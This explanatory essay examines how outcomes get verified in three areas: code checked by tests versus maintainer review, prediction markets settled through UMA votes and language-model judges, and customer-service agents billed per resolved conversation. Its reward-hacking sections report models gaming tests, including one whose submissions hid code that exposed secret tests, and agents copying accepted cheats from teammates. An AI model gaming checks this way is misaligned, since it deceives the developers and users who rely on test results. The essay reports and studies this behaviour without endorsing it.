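A program that checks code can run the code itself, thousands of times if necessary, whereas invoice-matching software has only records of the goods. Programmers write tests for this purpose, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra program that crashed when a user entered (2*x)/(x-1). The test enters the same expression and checks that SymPy returns the right formula. A project's tests are together called its test suite, and a change passes if every test succeeds.

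Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it, but human maintainers usually make the final decision. They review each change and either merge it into the official version or ask for revisions.

SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), grades code with tests and without review by maintainers. Each task comes from a problem that one of 12 Python projects has already solved. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass every test to be accepted. Some of the tests fail on the old code, so passing them shows that the agent fixed the problem. The others already passed on the old code, and passing them again shows that the agent broke nothing they cover.

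OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of these tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3%. It released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon began quoting their scores on it.

### What the maintainers decided

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept the code that passed its tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, although it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed.

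The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even in software, then, careful experts often disagree with a project's earlier decision. On average, the maintainers rated these changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests. On average, the agents' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

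Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would turn away roughly half of the changes that pass. Based on the averages, that share is 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

The unadjusted figure is more useful to maintainers who want to know how many AI-written changes they would merge as they stand. The adjusted figure is better for judging the code itself, because these maintainers were strict with human-written changes too. But its baseline is only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points.

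The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem despite passing every test. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its code didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, including style, where GPT-5 was weak.

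METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally accompany review. However, METR favoured the agents in one respect by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would often count against a real contribution.

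### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released in 2026. Joel Becker, who co-wrote it, expects gaps of this size to close quickly because AI capabilities double every few months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

Newer models pass nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks that take a person between 15 minutes and an hour. The same model did much worse on Senior SWE-Bench, which also grades code quality. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% each for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model solved 33 tasks to that standard, but only 13 tasks were the same for all three.

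Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closest to the maintainers' own standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In October the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

These scores are weaker evidence than METR's because the tasks are different and probably harder. METR compared two verdicts on the same changes, so difficulty could not explain the gap. FrontierCode also gives partial credit for meeting lesser criteria, so a score of 45.5% isn't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Cognition also sells its own coding agent, Devin. Still, the results suggest the newest models often fall short of what maintainers want.

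### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention.

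One task asked for an improvement to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original programmer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name. The task description doesn't mention the name, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked its code.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that were hard for its model. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. METR also checked for false rejections and found a valid solution among the failures for only 1 of 27 problems, but it hadn't chosen those problems at random. If false rejections are more common than that, the gap between the tests and the maintainers is somewhat smaller than METR's figures suggest.

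OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken. The cause was much the same. Programmers write tests to confirm a specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and don't intend them as a standard for every possible solution.

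The second audit also compared a review by engineers with an AI-assisted one, in which agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision. The two reviews largely agreed that the flagged tasks were faulty. But the engineers named overly lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. A buyer who relied on agents to check the tests might therefore miss some of these lenient tests.

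An agent can pass an unfair test because it remembers the original solution. One task from Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its code may have been good, but these passes are weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem.

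### Training against a test

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This takes little human effort because nobody has to read the code, but a bad solution that passes gets the same reward as a good one.

Suppose an agent trains on 100 problems, and a shortcut can fool the tests on ten of them. At first the agent solves 40 problems properly and happens to use the shortcut on two others, so 2 of its 42 passes (5%) are false. After training, it solves 55 properly and uses the shortcut on all ten, so 10 of its 65 passes (15%) are false. Its test score has risen by 23 points, but it properly solves only 15 more problems. A company that pays an AI supplier by measured results gives the supplier a similar incentive to use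 shortcuts.

METR (2025) warned that pushing up benchmark scores could encourage this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, without making developers more productive. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

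METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would take) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It also noted that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so training may not be the only cause.

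### Copying an accepted cheat

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by returning that answer. Vaid told agents not to write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

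Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected by the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label explains part of this. One sentence saying that a team's rule was to accept code that passed the visible tests raised cheating to 30 out of 68 among agents working alone, even though they had no cheat to copy. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But other agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

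False rejections increased cheating. When agents saw six teammates' honest solutions fail, 14% cheated, even though they had no cheat to copy. None cheated when the file was empty.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The warnings helped much less in teams where a cheat had already passed the tests.

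At least one model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before then. Hidden tests with the right expected answers would have caught these cheats.

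### A wrong test and a missing test

A maintainer may reject a passing change because the tests measured the wrong thing, or because the project had no test for the quality at issue. Better tests can solve the first problem. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), researchers looked for faulty code that had passed its tests and turned the scripts that exposed its faults into new tests. They kept a new test only if the faulty code failed it while the original repair and every other apparently sound solution passed. Requiring the other solutions to pass helps avoid the `get_annotation` problem, because it stops a test from demanding one particular solution. But the researchers couldn't add a test for 81 tasks, most often because they had no second sound solution to try it on.

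Sometimes nobody measures a quality that could be measured, such as speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster and found that only one in nine included a performance test. A maintainer could ask for timings from before and after each change.

Asking the agent to write the missing tests may not help much. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. FrontierCode guards against this by running an agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail.

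Other qualities are harder to test. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks, and METR staff reviewed 15 of the results. Four had passed all the tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. A program can check formatting, but whether documentation is clear depends on the reader.

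*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of code that works but is poorly designed. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. This flaw was a reason to reject the code under the grading criteria.

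Once a maintainer has thought of that rule, an agent can enforce it. FrontierCode uses a judge model to check code against written criteria for qualities such as readability, much as automated graders do for professional documents and designs. A person must still decide what matters in a particular project.

Maintainers make mistakes too. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes after maintainers merged them. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for human-written changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the others. In Nelson's terms, a hidden bug is an experience quality, so the tests and the maintainer may both be unable to detect it on delivery.

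## Prediction markets: factual questions that turn on a word

In prediction markets, people bet on future events by buying and selling shares. On Polymarket, one of the best known, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Once the event is over, someone has to decide which shares pay, and they can't rerun the event the way programmers can rerun a disputed test.

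Some bets can be settled without judgement. If the question is whether bitcoin's price will rise within a set hour, a program compares two readings from a price feed, much as Fizzy compared a delay with a threshold. Questions about wars or politicians rarely have such a feed. For these, Polymarket publishes rules that specify the source of evidence, the end date and how to treat unusual cases, and it gets the verdict through UMA, a separate blockchain project.

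### Proposals, bonds and votes

UMA calls its procedure an optimistic oracle because it treats an answer as correct unless someone objects. Polymarket's documentation describes these steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome is final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
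3. A challenge starts a second round with a new proposal, which stands if nobody challenges it.
4. A second challenge sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. They can debate it online for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake.

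Under an older version of Polymarket's rules, a proposer who won the vote received half of the challenger's $750 bond. A challenged proposer therefore stood to gain $375 or lose $750, and would profit on average only if the chance of winning was above two-thirds. The risk of losing $750 discourages careless proposals, but it is small for a trader with $100,000 at stake.

Kota (2026) reports in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. Many of the challenges are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Voters decided that the proposal had come too early in 54% of them, chose "Yes" in 25% and chose "No" in 19%. The remaining 2% ended as "unknown".

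### A suit and a minerals deal

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. It drew more than $200 million in trading. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces were not a matching set. People proposed and challenged both answers, and UMA's voting process produced a final "No". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the backlash from traders, who complained that the interpretation was subjective and that too few people held too much power. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied that anyone had manipulated the result.

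Both sides could see what Zelenskyy had worn, but they disagreed about the meaning of "suit", which more photographs would not have settled. Polymarket could have avoided most of the trouble by defining a suit as a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, or by naming a newspaper whose description would count. As with Hart's high-ash coal, the contract lacked a criterion that someone could have written in advance.

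The dispute over a Ukrainian minerals deal was different because the question seems to have had a correct answer. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April had about $7 million in trading. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. Someone proposed "Yes" anyway, others challenged it, and the voters accepted it. Polymarket blamed a "governance attack" by a large holder of UMA tokens. If Liu and colleagues are right about the evidence, the correct answer was "No" and the verdict was a false acceptance.

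In 2025, the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a result, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets. The survey also notes that voters may hesitate to vote for the correct answer if they see large holders backing a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues work out how much stake would make an attack unprofitable. Suppose the voters have staked W dollars, a share α of the stake decides the vote, and anyone who votes for a false answer loses their stake. An attack that would gain π dollars then doesn't pay as long as

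αW ≥ π.

With α = 0.65, a market where an attacker could gain $13 million needs at least $20 million of stake behind the vote. Liu and colleagues checked this condition against 3,029 challenged markets, counting all the money in open positions as the possible gain. In 24 of them, the combined stake of all UMA voters would have been too small. This probably overstates the gain, since an attacker would rarely hold every losing share. But the formula also overstates UMA's security, because UMA treats the winning answer as correct by definition, so a majority that votes for a false answer keeps its stake.

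Disputes over wording have continued. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran was stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Another market depended on whether a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy counted if it happened before the deadline but became public afterwards. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit now alleges Polymarket's way of finding the truth can be manipulated.

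### Models that agree with the final result

A language model might seem a fairer judge because it owns no shares or tokens. Wen and colleagues tested this on past disputes. They retrieved 140,582 events from Polymarket in October 2025 and found 558 that someone had disputed, of which 259 had reached a final result. Five models then searched the web and decided each of the 259 three times under Polymarket's rules, and each model's majority answer counted.

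| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three models are effectively tied. Only four markets separate them, and with 259 cases the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

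The models' stability, which Wen and colleagues present as a strength, is weak evidence of accuracy. A model could always read "suit" too strictly and still be perfectly stable. In Wen and colleagues' results, GPT-4o Search Preview repeated itself far more often than GPT-4o but agreed with the final result less often.

Agreement with UMA is also a doubtful measure of correctness. In a market like the minerals deal, a model that got the facts right would be marked wrong because the voters made a mistake. Disagreement in a market like the suit may only reflect a different interpretation of a word from that of the largest token holders.

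Some of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote. Wen and colleagues included any resolved market with at least one challenge, and they describe a typical history of a proposal, a challenge, a second proposal and a result. Under Polymarket's rules, that sequence means nobody challenged the second proposal. In such cases the models were matching an answer everyone had accepted, which is presumably easier than matching the result of a contested vote.

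The models may also have read the answer. Wen and colleagues' prompt told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but the paper describes no filter on the search results. A model could have opened a later article by mistake, or its training data could have included the outcome. Even a model that followed the instruction could have found traders discussing which way the vote was going, or the market price, which often points to the likely result.

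### A baseline for the 89.58%

The study doesn't report how well a trivial rule would have done, such as always answering "No". If a is a model's agreement rate and b is the rate for the trivial rule, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved is

(a − b) / (1 − b).

If 56% of the markets resolved "No", DeepSeek achieved (0.896 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 76% of the possible improvement over always answering "No". If 80% did, the figure falls to 48%. A tougher baseline would be to choose the answer the market price favoured just before the decision. A model that couldn't beat this baseline would add nothing to what traders already knew.

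Kota did report a baseline, in a test of three small or older models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Always answering "No" would have been right 59% of the time. The models' combined vote was right 83.43% of the time, which closed about 60% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. All three models received the same search results, which excluded anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. This cutoff is a firmer limit than an instruction, but the extra day could still let in news of the result.

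Most of these questions were ordinary, yet the score is lower than the one Wen and colleagues found on disputed questions. The difference may be due to weaker models, leaked answers, or a more lopsided mix of results in the disputed set.

Accuracy was above 92% for questions about sports and finance but below 67% for questions about cryptocurrency and companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern on Polymarket questions. In a test by Chainlink Labs, a model answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly. Overall, GPT-4o was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the answers that people propose to UMA.

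Kota also looked for a way to tell which questions needed a human judge. When all three models agreed and were confident, which happened on only 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. Settling those questions automatically would have produced about 12 wrong verdicts in 560 and left more than 600 questions for people. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

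Newer models would probably score higher on all these tests. Better research would help with a question like the minerals deal, where the evidence was public, but it would not settle whether Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit, because the rules left that open.

### Predicting disputes from the rules

If a model could spot questions likely to be disputed, Polymarket could reword them before anyone placed a bet. Wen and colleagues also tested this, using 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. They gave four models only the rules and dates for each event, along with 12 worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged a third of the disputed events and about a fifth of the undisputed ones.

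It would do far worse in practice, because disputes are rare. Across all 140,582 events, those rates would produce about 28,000 warnings, and only about 190 of them, or one in 150, would be right.

Wen and colleagues conclude that wording gives only a weak signal and that most disputes come from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. But GPT-4o scored just 40% on 1,098 events, too far below 50% to be chance. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 60%, higher than any model in the study. The rules or dates therefore contained some useful information, but GPT-4o used it the wrong way round. One possible reason is that models predict disputes from vague language, while nearly a third of the disputed events were about sports, where the wording is usually plain.

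### A judge model that rules first

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which a judge model rules first and traders can pay to challenge its ruling. The market is designed for questions that no future event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Traders bet on the answer and submit evidence, for example a test question with its correct answer.

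The judge model decides whether to admit each piece of evidence, and it should reject anything irrelevant, wrong or already submitted. For a limited time, traders can then bid for the right to challenge the decision by offering a stake. The winning bidder writes a counter-argument, and the same judge model rules again. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the decision changes, and loses the stake otherwise.

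The judge model doesn't choose the winner directly. Once enough evidence has come in, a program works out the share that supports each answer, θ, and draws the result at random, with better odds for the answer that has more support. With two answers, A and B, the chance that A wins is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)/τ)),

where a larger τ makes the draw more random. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly and model B answers 50. With τ = 0.1, A wins 88% of the time.

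The randomness is meant to limit what traders gain by withholding evidence that hurts their bets. But suppose one trader holds ten of the 100 questions, and the designer wants to guarantee that this trader can't shift the odds by more than five percentage points. The bound that Hossain and colleagues prove then requires τ to be at least 1, and A wins only 55% of the time. They reply that whoever set up the market can ignore the draw and look at the evidence directly. That may be enough for someone comparing models, but a supplier is unlikely to accept a payment that depends on a nearly even draw.

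Their proofs also assume that the judge model admits the right evidence. Appealing to the same model can correct an oversight, but is less likely to correct a misunderstanding that affects both rulings. An appeal could even make a good ruling worse. When Kota let models debate, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any of the three models alone, because models abandoned correct answers when others argued confidently for wrong ones. A challenger with money at stake has an incentive to be just as persuasive, and the design doesn't let the trader who submitted the evidence reply. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure and that the design isn't ready for a market with real money.

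Liu and colleagues would send appeals to a different judge. Token holders would vote first, and anyone who thinks the result is wrong could post a bond to appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stake of those who voted for a false answer. They limit the design to questions with a definite answer, because it would make no sense to punish voters for how they interpret a word like "suit".

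### Settling disputes at the end of 2026

People still decide the contested cases on both exchanges. Kalshi's staff check each outcome against sources named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee handles the ambiguous ones. On Polymarket, UMA's token holders decide after a second challenge. Polymarket can also publish a clarification while a market is open. Voters should take it into account, but it can't change the question's basic intent.

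The newer software gives administrators more control. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, reviewed the code that connects UMA to the second version of Polymarket's contracts in July. Administrators can restrict who may propose an outcome, and a trusted operator has to finalise each result. The code sets no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved. If the oracle gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter the result.

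A Polymarket contract pays "Yes" if bitcoin leaves any wallet belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified creator, by the end of 2026. Anyone can look up a transfer on the public blockchain, but under the rules a wallet is Satoshi's only if Arkham, a company that labels blockchain addresses, labels it as such. A transfer stops counting if Arkham removes the label. On 6 December 2026 the market was in final review after traders had challenged two proposals to resolve it as "Yes", according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

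## Customer service billed by the resolved conversation

Fin, an AI agent that answers customers for shops, software firms and other businesses, costs $0.99 for each successful outcome. Fin's seller uses its own system to determine whether one occurred. A customer who gets a poor answer from a support chatbot usually has no say in whether the business pays for it, whereas anyone with $750 can challenge a proposed answer on Polymarket.

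Intercom launched Fin in 2023 and has since renamed itself after the product. More than 7,000 teams were using Fin by March 2026, according to Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). In June, Salesforce agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

### What Intercom counts as an outcome

For customer support, Fin's pricing page lists two kinds of resolution and one kind of handoff:

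- In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped".
- In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom assumes this after 24 hours of silence following Fin's last answer.
- In a procedure handoff, Fin completes a set of steps that the business designed to end with a person or another automated process taking over.

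Intercom charges once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. Greetings and clarifying questions don't count as answers. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the charge.

On 12 March 2026, Intercom changed its pricing unit from resolutions to outcomes, which made handoffs billable (Fin, 2026). Intercom explained that some businesses want a person to confirm sensitive steps, such as those in a billing dispute. Fin might collect the details and update the records before handing off, but Intercom earned nothing for this under the old rule.

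Fin also escalates a conversation to a person when the customer asks for one or seems frustrated. These escalations are free, as are those that follow a general rule the business has set for all conversations. A handoff written into a particular procedure costs $0.99, though the customer may not notice any difference.

The pricing page also covers a customer who is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves. Intercom counts this as an assumed resolution and charges the business $0.99, unless Fin detected the frustration and escalated the conversation. The charge can therefore depend on whether the customer expresses the frustration, for example by typing "this is useless", before closing the window.

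One exception is harder to defend. Businesses can have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person but leaves without giving that information, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

Some of the company's publicity describes a stricter rule that would exclude assumed resolutions. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says businesses pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* likewise says the company counts only issues "confirmed solved".

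### One hundred conversations

Suppose a shop's customers have 100 conversations with Fin, and someone later finds out whether Fin really helped each customer. The figures are invented.

| What the customer does | Conversations | Billed | Helped by Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks Fin for its answer | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Leaves after an answer that worked | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Leaves after an answer that didn't work | 12 | 12 | 0 |
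| Asks for a person, then leaves when Fin asks for details | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Goes through a planned handoff | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks for a person or shows frustration, and reaches one | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves when Fin asks a clarifying question | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 60 |

The shop pays $75.24 for 76 outcomes. Fin didn't help in 18 of them, so nearly a quarter of the charges are false acceptances. Two other conversations are false rejections, because Fin solved the customer's first problem before the customer returned with a new question that only a person could answer.

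Fin's resolution rate, which leaves out handoffs, would be 68% in this example, close to the 67% average Intercom reported in March. But 40 of those 68 customers simply left after an answer, and Fin could have helped all of them or none. The total number of customers helped could therefore be anywhere from 32 to 72 without changing the bill or the resolution rate.

Intercom doesn't appear to publish how many of Fin's resolutions are confirmed and how many are assumed. A business can count each kind among the conversations it paid for, though this won't show which silent customers were satisfied.

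The refund covers only some failures. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum, one user points out that a customer may read Fin's answer, find that it doesn't help and email the company three days later. Intercom treats the email as a new conversation, so the business pays for Fin's answer and then for an employee to deal with the same problem.

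### A rival that checks the conversation

Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours instead of 24. If the customer hasn't asked for more help by then, a language model judges from the conversation whether the AI agent resolved the request satisfactorily. Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions." Those that fail are "contained resolutions" and are free, as are conversations that a person had to finish. A verified resolution costs $1.50 if the business commits to a quantity in advance and $2 otherwise, as Tutova (2026) reported in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*.

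The extra check should catch an answer that plainly missed the question. It is less useful when the answer reads well but its instructions don't work in the customer's account, because that failure happens outside the conversation. Intercom may eventually add a similar check. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, told Stripe that the company relied on "basic rules" to decide whether a resolution was successful, and that she expected AI to do this in future.

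Zendesk's published success rate now includes conversations that Zendesk doesn't charge for. Until May 2026, its "automated resolution rate" was the share of conversations that ended in a verified resolution. Zendesk then added contained resolutions to the rate but still charges only for verified ones (Zendesk, 2026). If 50 of 100 conversations are verified and another 20 are contained, the rate rises from 50% to 70% although the service and the bill haven't changed. A buyer who compares two sellers' rates needs to know what each seller counts.

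In November, Zendesk introduced an optional plan that charges from $0.99 for each resolved customer issue. The definition Tutova quotes covers issues resolved "by AI, a human, or both". Zendesk evaluates these outcomes itself, whereas an outside firm calculated whether Jamaica's hurricane bond should pay.

### Satisfaction that never reaches the transcript

A customer who leaves without comment may have had the problem solved, given up, or been interrupted. Even thanks can be mere politeness. Companies have traditionally asked customers to rate the service, but most don't answer. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that businesses sent the company's short survey after 39% of conversations and 21% of recipients responded, so only 8% of all conversations received a rating.

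The customers who respond may also differ from those who don't. If very pleased and very angry customers are the most likely to respond, the ratings are weak evidence of what the majority in between thought.

Satisfaction depends on what the customer expected, too. In the 1980s the marketing researchers A. Parasuraman, Valarie Zeithaml and Leonard Berry developed SERVQUAL, a questionnaire that asks customers about their expectations of a type of service and their perceptions of a particular company. Its 22 pairs of questions cover reliability, responsiveness, assurance, empathy and tangibles such as equipment and premises. For each pair, the score is

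quality = perception − expectation.

Suppose two customers have identical conversations with the agent, wait three days for a refund, and rate the speed 5 out of 7. If one expected a 3 and the other a 7, their scores are +2 and −2.

In 1992 Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor disputed the practice of subtracting customers' expectations from their perceptions. They argued that perceptions alone measure service quality better, since customers may already take their expectations into account when they rate the company. Even with this simpler measure, the model still has to guess from the transcript how a customer perceived the service.

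### Testing models against customers' ratings

Several 2026 studies compared a model's estimate of customer satisfaction with the rating the customer gave. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. The conversations ran through Intercom's system, but Potteiger describes the replies as coming from support agents, so the study doesn't measure Fin's performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated the customer's satisfaction in each conversation from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations, or 5.55%.

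The estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. A simpler label for the customer's tone (positive, neutral or negative) had a correlation of 0.36. With the ratings grouped into favourable (4 or 5) and unfavourable (1 to 3), the model's estimates matched the customers' ratings 91% of the time. But 91% of the ratings were favourable, so labelling every customer as satisfied would have been equally accurate.

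The model found only about 110 of the 355 unfavourable ratings (31%), and about half of its warnings were false alarms. One customer complained that a donation had gone through twice, asked for a refund and got what they called "a definite run around". The customer gave a rating of 1, but the model estimated a 4.

In the invented example, 40 customers left after an answer, and Fin hadn't helped 12 of them. A check with these error rates would catch about 4 of those 12 and wrongly reject about 1 of the other 28, so the shop would still pay for about 8 failures. This is only a rough guide to Zendesk's check, because a rating reflects more than whether the agent solved the problem, and Zendesk doesn't give an error rate in its description of the check.

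The model was more useful at the extremes. Customers whose satisfaction it estimated at 5 gave an average rating of 4.7. About 3% of them gave an unfavourable rating, compared with about 86% of those it estimated at 1. A business could reasonably use the lowest estimates to choose which conversations an employee should read first.

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found a stronger correlation of 0.65 with an older model, GPT-4.1. They studied one consumer-goods company's 8,880 conversations with customers over 30 days, held through a chat assistant or by telephone. Customers rated 537 of them, about 6%, and the correlation comes from 385 rated chats.

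They then read the 83 chats in which the model's estimate and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 39 of them the estimate was too high, usually because the assistant had been polite and fluent without completing the task. One customer asked where to buy a product, but the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1.

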